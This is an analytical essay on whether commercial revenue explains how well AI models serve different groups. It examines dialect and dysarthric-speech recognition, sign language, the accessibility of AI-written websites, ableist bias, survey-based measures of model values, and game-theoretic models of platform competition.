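Dialects allow comparisons within one language, whose speakers can differ greatly in income. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) tested translation and speech recognition on dialects of languages including Arabic, Spanish, German and Bengali. Neither total GDP nor population correlated significantly with performance. Similarity to the best-served dialect did, at 0.48 for translation into a dialect and 0.69 for translation out of it. In multilingual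 speech recognition, dialects with richer speakers did worse. The systems are old, but this is some evidence against the revenue-weighting claim, since a company seeking revenue should have put richer dialects first. One could object, as with African American Language, that most of these speakers can already use the standard variety.

The same reply reveals a flaw in the footprint measure. The measure assigns Irish 21.7% of Ireland's GDP, but virtually everyone who speaks Irish also speaks English and can already subscribe in English. Improving a model's Irish may therefore bring in almost no extra revenue, far less than improving its Japanese would. Nobody seems to have measured this extra revenue for a large set of languages. Such a measure would make GPT-5.4's Maltese even harder to explain by revenue, but it might fit the open-weight models' poor Irish better than the footprint does.

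Better statistics on the same kind of data would not settle the question. If researchers compared languages with equal amounts of web text and found that speakers' income made no difference to model quality, income could still be the underlying cause, because rich speakers put more text online. If income did make a difference, the reason could be revenue or text that public collections miss, such as books and broadcasts. Model quality can also affect the amount of text, since people write more in a language that their software handles well.

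## How well assistants serve disabled users

It is hard to tell whether Hausa lags because its speakers are poor or because it has little text, since the two often go together. Disability is a different test, because disabled people live in rich markets as well as poor ones. The European Parliament's *Accessibility requirements for products and services* (2019) puts the number of people in the EU with some degree of disability at more than 80 million. Disabled people tend to earn less than their neighbours, but companies would still have a good commercial reason to court a group that large.

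The group is this large only if it includes people with very different needs. Captions don't help a blind person, and a screen reader doesn't help someone whose speech the software can't recognize. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, put the prevalence of dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech, at 170 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 765,000 people in the EU would have it. They would speak more than 24 languages, and their speech would range from slightly slurred to almost unintelligible. Under the profit condition, a company has to recover the fixed cost of serving each need from a small number of users.

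Some disabled people cannot use an assistant properly because its app doesn't work with their screen reader or its voice input gets their words wrong. Others can use it but get worse answers, such as condescending ones. The code a model writes also affects disabled people who have never used the assistant, if they visit a website built with that code.

### Speech that software misunderstands

Many people with dysarthria also have trouble typing, so voice may be their only practical way to use a computer. In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognition services on 732 recordings of eight dysarthric English speakers, without adapting the services to the speakers. The table shows the word error rate for four of the services. The rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. It is usually below 5%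 on typical speech.

| Service | Mild dysarthria | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |

The models transcribed people with mild dysarthria about as well as everyone else, but their transcripts of people with severe dysarthria were close to useless. GPT-4o did badly on severe dysarthria partly because it sometimes switched to another language. Asking it for a word-for-word transcript in English lowered its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. Testing it with a few dysarthric speakers before release would probably have caught this problem. However, only four of the speakers in the study had severe dysarthria, and the companies have since released newer models.

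Scarce data explains much of the gap. Until 2023, the largest suitable public collection of dysarthric English had 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois, has since recorded far more. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon et al., 2025) describes a competition that used 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The best existing model the organisers tried, Whisper large-v2, had an error rate of 17.8% on the final test. The winning team reduced this to 8.1% by fine-tuning a public model from Nvidia.

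Whisper large-v3, the newer model, did worse than large-v2 on these speakers, with an error rate of 22.8%. Better general models therefore do not always help disabled users, though they seem to have helped Maltese speakers. But a team that fine-tuned large-v3 on the project's recordings, and also changed how it divided them up, reduced the error rate to 10.0%. The team used only 290 hours of training audio, while OpenAI had trained large-v2 on 680,000 hours. A small amount of the right data made a large difference, so what had been missing was somebody willing to collect it.

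Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have backed the project since its launch in 2022, and their employees are among the co-authors of the challenge paper. Sharing the fixed cost makes a small group easier to serve, and none of the five companies gains an advantage over the others. They have made a real effort for people who bring in little revenue, but the recordings are all in English from the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. People with Parkinson's supplied 73% of the training speech because the project recruited nobody else for most of 2023.

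Some people's speech differs so much from everyone else's that they need their own speech recognition model. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes earlier work by Google's Project Euphonia, which substantially reduced errors by fine-tuning each model on recordings of a single speaker. The computing may be cheap, but the speaker has to make the recordings, which Alsayegh and Masood describe as often impractical or burdensome.

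A transcript with a lower error rate can also be less useful. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a speaker asks "how do you spell exercise". A system that writes "how do you feel exercise" gets one word in five wrong, and one that writes "how to spell exercise" gets two wrong, but only the second would get the speaker a useful answer. The project therefore also scored meaning, using a formula fitted to the judgments of six human readers.

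### Sign languages

General-purpose models have been much worse at sign languages than at mild dysarthria. *SLU-2K* (2026) tested whether models' translations of signing videos preserved enough meaning for a second model to answer multiple-choice questions about the videos. The second model did no better than guessing when given translations from Google's Gemini 3 Flash or a small Qwen model. Neither translation model had any special training in sign language, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so the result may already be out of date.

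*Large Sign Language Models* (2025) blames the relative scarcity of large, varied and good datasets. As with dysarthria, the data is scarce partly because it is expensive to collect. Signing leaves no written text for developers to download, so someone has to film signers and pay people who know the language to annotate the videos. Almost all of the work done for American Sign Language then has to be repeated for Chinese or British signers, who use different languages.

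Most deaf people can type, so a company may see little revenue in supporting sign language. But like the Hausa speakers who switch to English, some deaf people are typing in a second language. Researchers have begun to build better tests of how well models understand sign language. *CNSL-bench* (2026) matches entries from the dictionary of Chinese National Sign Language with pictures and videos, and members of the Deaf community took part in its human assessment.

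### Web pages that models write

Screen readers rely on labels in a website's code, so a blind user hears only "button" when a button has an icon but no label. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents built 90 websites from plain-language requests that did not mention accessibility. None of the sites passed automatic checks against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard. The sites had an average of 80 faulty elements each, and every site had text that contrasted too little with its background.

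Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test. The agents also knew about accessibility, since it came up in 39 of the 81 runs whose reasoning the researchers could read, but none of them tested for it. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a research review, describes an older experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo wrote homepages for a banking app. After the models reviewed their own work, experts rated the severity of the remaining problems at zero. So even older models could write accessible code for simple pages, but they had to be asked.

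Testing for these faults costs very little. For the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC), a public ranking, 37 models each built 28 kinds of page, which were then tested with a free checking tool. The whole January 2026 run cost $148 in model fees. A developer could use the same tool as a reward signal in training, so the fixed cost can't explain why models still make these mistakes.

The way developers collect preferences may be a better explanation. A sighted judge comparing two web pages can't see that one lacks screen-reader labels, and may even prefer the one with pale grey text. The developer who pays for the coding assistant may not notice either, and the blind visitor who does notice isn't the AI company's customer. AIMAC similarly criticises Anthropic's published web design instructions for focusing mostly on looks and barely mentioning accessibility.

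Models may also have learned inaccessible design from the web. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of detectable errors per page on the million most popular home pages rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. Pages made by AI may even be more accessible than existing ones. AIMAC's *Education* results show an average of 12.2 faults on the models' education pages, compared with 47.0 on real ones, although the two figures come from different checkers.

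A company's business model doesn't predict its models' results. OpenAI models took the first three places in AIMAC's ranking, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came last. But of the four models Huq and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest average score and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, below the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

Huq and colleagues also gave the agents a file of accessibility instructions and had them rebuild 24 of the sites. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the share of functions that worked fell from 97% to 78%. A company whose customers pay for working software might therefore leave such instructions out. But a narrower file, with scripts for checking contrast, raised the score to 92.6 and left 94% of functions working.

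Automatic checks are a poor substitute for disabled testers. Three blind people tried one site from each of the three projects. They found ten, seven and five problems in a meal planner with 15 faulty elements, but only two or three each in a travel journal with 25. Many of the problems flagged by automatic checks concern colour contrast, which matters to people with low vision but not to someone who can't see the screen. A model trained only to pass these checks could improve its score without becoming much more useful to blind people.

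### Advice and attitudes

*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 35 general questions, such as how to make workplaces more welcoming to disabled people, and recorded which of nine types of disability each answer covered. GPT-4.1 did best, covering 64% of the types on average. Several models mentioned vision in more than 90% of their answers, but few mentioned speech in more than 30%. Mental health also got little attention.

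This order doesn't match the size of the groups, since depression and anxiety are far more common than blindness, and it doesn't obviously match their spending. Models may just repeat the emphasis of existing writing on accessibility, which is largely about ramps, captions and screen readers. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, so a model had to leave something out. GPT-4.1 helped write the questions and score the answers, and the questions were checked by two annotators whom the researchers don't describe as disabled.

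Prejudice against disabled people can take forms that a test for insults would miss, such as excessive praise. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. The model often added overly positive remarks about that candidate while subtly playing down their experience. *ABLEIST* (2025), which examines hiring scenarios written by models, has separate categories for treating disabled people as children, as tokens and as inspirations to others.

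Models also have trouble recognising prejudice in other people's writing. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025) found that four models could identify language about autism but often missed what was offensive about it, because they relied on keywords while human annotators considered who was speaking and why. Dash and colleagues cite a comparison in which models rated 100 ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. A developer who uses such a model to judge an assistant's responses during training may teach the assistant to tolerate remarks that disabled users find offensive.

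Disabled people sometimes prefer AI judgment to human judgment. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language with those of trained annotators from the disability community. Disabled participants agreed with both equally often. They significantly preferred GPT-4o's annotations for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. Developers now publish so little about their annotators that outsiders can't tell how many are disabled.

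### Features that sell to everyone

Companies can serve disabled people profitably when other customers want the same features. People watch captioned videos on noisy trains and dictate messages while they cook. The Council of the EU makes a similar case for its accessibility rules, which it expects to benefit many older people as well as disabled people.

Image description is the best example of an AI assistant feature that benefits disabled users and also has plenty of other buyers. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, one of its launch partners was Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The app began using the model to describe photographs. It is free for blind users, and companies pay to offer customer support through it. OpenAI would have taught its models to read images even without demand from blind users, because office workers want help with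 charts and screenshots.

Designing for ordinary customers does much less for disabled users whose needs few others share. Ordinary customers want software that recognizes their speech when they have a cold or an accent, which also helps people with mild dysarthria, but they have no use for a model that recognizes severely dysarthric speech. Similarly, sighted customers never hear the labels that a screen reader reads aloud. However, companies that sell AI agents may now have a new reason to want an accessible web, because agents that operate websites often rely on the same labels to find the right button.

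### Accessibility law and public contracts

Law can give a group influence that its spending doesn't. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025 to a fixed list of consumer products and services, which includes computers, phones, banking, e-books and online shops but not AI assistants. The page where a consumer buys a ChatGPT subscription probably counts as e-commerce, which the Act defines as online services aimed at concluding a consumer contract. It is less clear that a conversation with ChatGPT about homework counts. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* advises companies that deploy consumer chatbots to consider accessibility under the Act.

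The technical standard behind the Act mostly covers interface features, such as contrast, labels and whether a service works with assistive technology. A chatbot could therefore meet the standard and still patronize disabled users. But the law can apply to code that models write, because a shop is responsible for its website even if a model wrote the code.

A French court in Caen ruled in June that the supermarket chain Carrefour's shopping site "cannot be merely a little accessible", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In Carrefour's own audit, the site met 71% of the accessibility requirements. Its faults included low contrast and poorly labelled links, the two kinds of fault that AIMAC finds most often in models' pages. All 90 sites in Huq's study would fail by the court's standard.

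The penalties are small so far. Carrefour must pay €500 a day, or about €180,000 a year, if it does not comply fully within six months. That could be less than the cost of the repairs. Level Access' *EAA Compliance in 2026* describes the first publicly reported fines, of €800 to €1,000 each, which Czechia imposed on four companies for having no accessibility statement. Austria had opened 84 proceedings without imposing a penalty. None of the companies named in these accounts is an AI developer.

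Some companies also don't have to comply. Service companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover of no more than €2 million are exempt, and these may be the most likely to have an AI agent build their whole website. In May, a court in Lille found the supermarket Auchan's shopping site inaccessible but dismissed the claim because it applied an older French threshold of €250 million in turnover. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Understanding French Website Accessibility Laws* points out that EU case law requires national courts to interpret their own law in line with directives as far as possible, so a higher court could decide differently.

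Public purchasing may affect AI companies more than fines do. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make the technology they buy, build and use accessible to disabled employees and the public, unless this would be an undue burden. People who can't use the software complain against the agency, not the supplier, but a supplier that wants the contract has to show how far its product meets the standards. EU rules also require public buyers to consider accessibility when writing technical specifications, except in justified cases.

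Suppose an agency wants to buy an assistant for 50,000 employees at $20 a month each, and 250 of them are blind. The blind employees' accounts are worth $60,000 a year, which might not pay for much work on making the assistant compatible with screen readers. If the agency will buy only an accessible product, the whole contract of $12 million a year depends on that work. The requirement multiplies the revenue at stake by 200, provided that the agency enforces it and has an accessible alternative to choose.

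Section 508's standards include rules for authoring tools, the software people use to create content for others. These tools must let authors produce accessible content and prompt them to do so. A coding assistant is arguably an authoring tool, and if so, an agency could require accessible code as well as an accessible chat window. Like the European standard, Section 508 does not regulate a model's attitudes.

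## Whose values assistants express, and whether revenue explains it

Software can detect a missing screen-reader label more easily than an answer that overlooks the user's religion. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) describes a Muslim user who asked a chatbot to complete the phrase "I'm going out with friends to drink …" and got "whiskey". One bad completion is weak evidence, so researchers compare models' answers to many questions with those of different groups of people. If the revenue-weighting claim holds for values, models' answers should be closest to those of the groups that pay most.

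### How researchers measure a model's values

The usual method is to give a model questions from an opinion survey. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, then calculated

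*match = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)*

The distance is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Identical sets have a match of 1.

Suppose a survey asks whether adult children have a duty to look after their parents at home.

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Match with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
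| Model | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | |
| Group A | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 0.97 |
| Group B | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.65 |

Turning the model's answers into group A's requires moving 10% of them one step, from "disagree" to "agree". The distance is 0.1, so the match is 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.97. For group B, 15% of the answers have to move from "disagree strongly" to "disagree", 50% from "disagree" to "agree", and 40% from "agree" to "agree strongly", which gives a distance of 1.05 and a match of 0.65.

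A model that always chose "disagree" would have a match of only 0.77 with group A, even though "disagree" is that group's most common answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers vary too little. A high score can also mislead, because a model that always picks the middle of a scale is never very far from anyone's answer.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as neutral on a political topic also shifts with the language of the prompt. The difference between two languages can shrink or reverse on another topic, so no language has a fixed lean. Some survey questions also make little sense for a model. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered "not at all" when asked how often police or soldiers interfere with people's private lives in a neighbourhood. This counted as agreement with Singaporeans and Germans, who were describing where they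 live, even though GPT-3.5 has no neighbourhood.

Asking a model for advice is closer to how people use assistants, but researchers then need a way to decide which values a long answer expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used GPT-4o for this, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80–91% of the time. Researchers can also show people several answers and ask which they prefer, but this only measures preferences among the answers shown. If all the answers are secular, a grieving person's choice can't show that they would like to hear something about faith.

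### Values before and after alignment training

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were trained only to predict text, and others were then trained further on human feedback. The table shows four of the nine.

| Match with Americans who | OpenAI davinci (text only) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (human feedback) | AI21 j1-grande (text only) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (human feedback) |
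| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| earn under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| earn $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| are very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| are liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

The models trained without human feedback were closest to people on low incomes. OpenAI's model trained with human feedback was closest to high earners and liberals. It matched every group less well, partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. AI21's model trained with human feedback was still closest to people on low incomes, so a company can use this training without tilting its model towards high earners. All nine models matched some Americans poorly, including Mormons, widowed people, over-65s and people who often attend religious services.

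*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries, testing one of Anthropic's models on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of people in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it.

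Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. Asking the model how a Russian would answer did make its answers most similar to Russians' answers, but it also produced stereotypes. When asked this way, the model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that only about 31% of Russians held.

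Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect, but neither study compared a single model's values before and after training in detail. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) did so for several small open-weight models, using 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before post-training, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans. Afterwards, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Its agreement with Americans also rose relative to Jordanians (from 0.3 points higher to 4.5) and Chinese people (from 1.4 to 3.1), but not significantly relative to Germans, Australians or Brazilians. The other models changed in similar ways.

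The "before" figures may be misleading. A small model that has only learned to predict text may pick options almost at random, and random answers most resemble those of the group most evenly split among the options. Llama 2's early agreement with Nigerians may therefore have little to do with Nigerian values.

### Religion, class and country in recent models

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times in English, took the most common answer, and compared it with those of 50,116 people who had taken the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. For each person and question,

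*match = 1 − (difference between the two answers) / (number of options)*

The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from religious people, unemployed people and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority. Of all the groups defined by religion, class, age or similar traits, they matched Muslims worst. Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians scored about 0.05 below Protestants, or a quarter of a step on a five-option question. The gap was slightly smaller between the people who felt best and worst off (0.04) and larger between Swedes and Bulgarians (0.09).

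These average differences are small, but they could hide large ones on particular subjects. Some questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and on these most of the models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. Wightman and colleagues think people with traditional views on these subjects may account for much of the religious gap. The group averages also don't separate religion from country. Many Orthodox respondents live in countries like Bulgaria, which the models match badly anyway.

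Differences between countries remained when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to have the same mix of education, religion, income and other traits. But the survey ranks each household's income within its own country, so the reweighting did not adjust for Swedes being richer than Bulgarians, and national wealth could still explain some of the differences.

Other studies find that models suit rich countries better. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which five GPT models expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later versions, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries, but a user has to know to do this. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as people of a given age,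 sex, education or income in 59 countries would. The models imitated people from richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately, and training on preference data did not systematically improve accuracy or equality. This study measures how well a model imitates people on request, which may differ from the values it expresses by default.

### What people choose and what they say they want

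*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, most of whose authors work at Meta, compared the answers people chose with those models gave to everyday requests, such as help with writing or planning a trip. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests in a local language and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, for instance by offering a bereaved person either spiritual or secular comfort.

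They scored the choices on two scales that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. In every country, the average person was near the middle, but many people were well to one side or the other. The 21 models varied much less. Their English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

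This uniformity also limits what a company can learn from preference data. When the researchers had a model write four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers also used GPT-4o to pick the answer closest to a chosen value, then trained Llama models on those picks. Training on PRISM's original answers hardly moved the models towards any of the four values, but when the answers were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models beat the originals 70–90% of the time. So a company could recruit judges in exact proportion to the world's population and still learn little about their religious preferences, because they would be choosing among secular answers. The researchers used the varied method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons,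 two thirds of them in languages other than English, from the same five countries.

People describe what they want from AI differently when they aren't given options to choose from. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Those who wanted the truth disagreed about where to find it. Some asked for expert consensus, some for every side of an argument, and some for facts that others consider too offensive to mention.

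Participants disagreed on other points. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Almost one participant in five didn't want AI to push opinions or show bias, but they named opposite biases, from "white male eurocentric" to "woke/liberal".

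Very few asked for an AI that shares their faith. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded only five of the 1,500 as wanting it to be devout. That could mean religious users mostly want a polite and accurate assistant, or that religion didn't come to mind. People with a graduate degree were 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. A company that relies on expert annotators may therefore underestimate how much other people care about politeness.

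### Revenue and four other explanations

Rich people's values could be over-represented for several reasons, which predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Whose values the assistant should express | What should change them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | Those of paying customers, including employers | A change in who pays |
| Training text | Those of people who write a lot online | Other text, or a question in another language |
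| Written rules | Those in the rules, however few people share them | A revision of the rules |
| Staff and annotators | Those of the people who design and judge the answers | Different staff or annotators |
| Law | Those that are safe to express where the company operates | A move to another country, mainly for regulated subjects |

**Revenue.** The revenue-weighting claim predicts the tilt towards high earners in Europe. But Wightman and colleagues found similar gaps between groups in all the models they tested, even though Mistral, DeepSeek and the American companies have different home markets. Age was the main exception, since some models matched young people better and others old people. The shift towards American opinion also appeared in Tülu and Starling, which research groups trained without customers to please. And the shift did not bring the models closer to Americans relative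 to Brazilians, although Brazil is poorer than China.

The preference data for both Tülu and Starling came from GPT-4's judgments, which weakens the comparison with research models. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 to suit its customers, the research groups could have unintentionally copied those customers' values. The same might be true of any company that trains on a competitor's answers.

A stronger objection is that the tilt looks bad for business. Religious Americans are a large market with plenty of money, and a company that wanted their subscriptions would be unlikely to choose to give them only secular answers. Matching the preferences of 41% of people makes commercial sense only if the other 59% don't care enough to leave. Otherwise, the company may not have noticed the mismatch, perhaps because it pays attention to customers' coding problems but doesn't think of religion as a product feature.

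**Training text.** *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports earlier findings that naming a country works better when its language is well represented in the training data. Ryan and colleagues found an even clearer effect when they asked 554 opinion questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls, but the assistant trained with it kept the preferences of Mistral's original model, apparently because such questions hardly came up in post-training.

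Shared text would also explain why companies on three continents produce similar models, and why the tilt is weaker in Hindi. It doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's models shifted from the views of low earners towards those of high earners after human feedback, since the models had learned from the internet both before and after that step. It also doesn't explain why people who spend little or no time online were among the groups that recent models matched best.

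**Written rules.** Anthropic's early principles are the most direct test of whether written rules change whose values a model expresses. Some of them encouraged non-Western perspectives, but the model's answers were still closer to Americans' views. That may be because the principles were few and general, while most of the training text was in English and most of the feedback came from North America. Rules seem to have more effect when they are specific. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, one source of Anthropic's constitution, proclaims equal rights for men and women, and models' survey answers support equal rights too. OpenAI's Model Spec, the basis of its political bias test, should likewise move answers on party politics towards the middle.

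If companies' rules differ, their models should refuse to answer at different rates. In the European survey, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the time, GPT-5.5 5% and DeepSeek V4 1%. However, two Mistral models differed by about 10 percentage points, so a company's general policy isn't the only cause. Wightman and colleagues also had to drop eight questions that not every model answered, most of them about controversial subjects or particular institutions. Their comparison therefore leaves out some of the questions on which rules probably matter most. On the remaining questions, Claude and DeepSeek favoured much the same groups despite their different refusal rates.

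Mihalcea and colleagues argue that annotators' beliefs and dataset developers' framing can both bias a model. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resembled InstructGPT's annotators. Hardly any of these annotators were over 65, and the models matched that age group badly. In Europe, models match people with doctorates noticeably better than people with master's degrees. This pattern fits the influence of research staff better than that of customers, few of whom have doctorates.

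Location explains assistants' values less well. Most of InstructGPT's annotators lived in Southeast Asia, though OpenAI's screening may have limited their influence on the model's values. Chinese and French developers should also differ from Californian ones, unless AI researchers everywhere have similar views. Researchers could find out whose values a model expresses by putting the European survey's questions to a company's staff, annotators and paying customers, and seeing which group the model most resembles, but nobody seems to have done this.

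Legal risk gives companies a reason to avoid hate speech, defamation and advice that could get someone killed, so its effects should be limited to certain subjects and differ between countries. China, for example, requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A European survey is a poor test of this effect because it has no questions about Taiwan or the Communist Party, and DeepSeek's models rarely refused to answer the questions it does have. But no law in any of these countries requires assistants to comfort the bereaved in secular terms, so law can't explain why answers to everyday requests are uniform.

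Shared training text and developers' choices in post-training explain the evidence better than revenue does. Revenue may still influence those choices, for example when a company decides which disagreements are worth studying. Researchers can test the revenue explanation by tracking how models change. OpenAI now earns most of its money from employers, so if the explanation is right, its next models should move towards the values of office workers and their managers, while models from companies with other customers should not.

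### Narrowing on purpose

A developer could reply that an assistant should not reflect everyone's values equally. One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women. An assistant that matched every group's answers would have to agree with the many people who say they do. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* argues that similarity to Western, rich and democratic populations is not necessarily bad, and Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to aim for a perfect match, since it could mean reproducing racist views.

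People's choices can also conflict with the facts. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations, they found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. Satisfying that user would have meant giving false medical information.

This reply justifies much of the gap on equal rights and public health. The gap Wightman and colleagues reported between Muslims and Protestants would be less worrying if it came entirely from questions about women and gay people, and repeating the comparison without those questions would show whether it does. But the reply doesn't justify the narrow range of answers to everyday requests, since an assistant can refuse to say that women make worse executives and still offer a prayer to a grieving Catholic who would welcome one.

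## What competition and personalization change

If a company's assistant serves some users poorly, such as Hausa speakers or religious users who get secular answers, a competitor could win them over by serving them better, provided they are willing to switch. This could happen even if the market leader never improves its own service to them. A company could also keep a single model and adapt its answers to each user. Economists and computer scientists have recently modeled both possibilities mathematically, and found that competition helps a neglected group in some cases and leaves it worse off in others.

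### Platforms choosing models

Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, describe a market with three layers. Developers train models, platforms each choose one model to offer, and users choose a platform. Users belong to types, and each model has a score for each type, which is the average quality of its answers as that type judges them. All users go to the platform that scores highest for their type. If several platforms tie, they split the type equally. A platform earns

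*sum over types of (type's share of all users × platform's share of the type × score)*

The market is in equilibrium when no platform can earn more by switching models while the others stay put.

In one of the paper's examples, two platforms compete for two types of user, who each make up half the population.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3, added later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for type A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
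| Score for type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When only the first two models exist, one platform offers model 1 and the other offers model 2. The first wins type A users and earns 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and the second wins type B users and earns 0.40. Neither gains by copying the other, because each would earn 0.4125 if both offered model 2 and 0.3125 if both offered model 1. Users get an average quality of 0.85. Model 1 stays in the market despite its much lower average score (0.625 against 0.825 for model 2) because it is slightly better for type A.

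Then a developer releases model 3. The platform with model 1 switches to it and earns 0.455 instead of 0.45. The other platform can keep model 2 and earn 0.40 from all type B users, or offer model 3 too and earn 0.42 from half of all users. It switches, and neither platform then has a reason to change. Quality rises from 0.90 to 0.91 for type A but falls from 0.80 to 0.77 for type B, so the average drops from 0.85 to 0.84. If one platform had kept model 2, the average would have risen to 0.855.

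The loss is small, and Wei and colleagues chose the numbers to show that it can happen. But it requires neither prejudice against type B nor a difference in income. When a good general model is available, a company may give up a specialised one because it can earn more from half of a big market than from all of a small one.

More platforms don't always help either. In another example, adding a third platform lowers average quality from about 0.215 to 0.210, because the platforms never stop switching models. Wei and colleagues also ran simulations with real image models fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures. In those simulations, adding platforms made users better off, though never as well off as the best possible choice of models would have made them.

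### How large a majority has to be

The paper also gives a condition under which all platforms offer the majority's favourite model. Let ρ be that model's smallest lead over any other model among the majority, and Γ the largest difference between it and any other model among everyone else. According to the paper, no platform will leave for another model if the majority's share of users is at least

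*1 − 1 / (1 + 2Γ/ρ)*

If Γ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, the threshold is 80%.

Wei and colleagues weight each type by its share of people, but their game can be extended to use its share of revenue instead. Suppose a 60% majority pays five times as much per head as the minority. Its revenue share is (0.6 × 5) / (0.6 × 5 + 0.4), or 88%. Weighting by revenue therefore moves the majority from well below the threshold to well above it.

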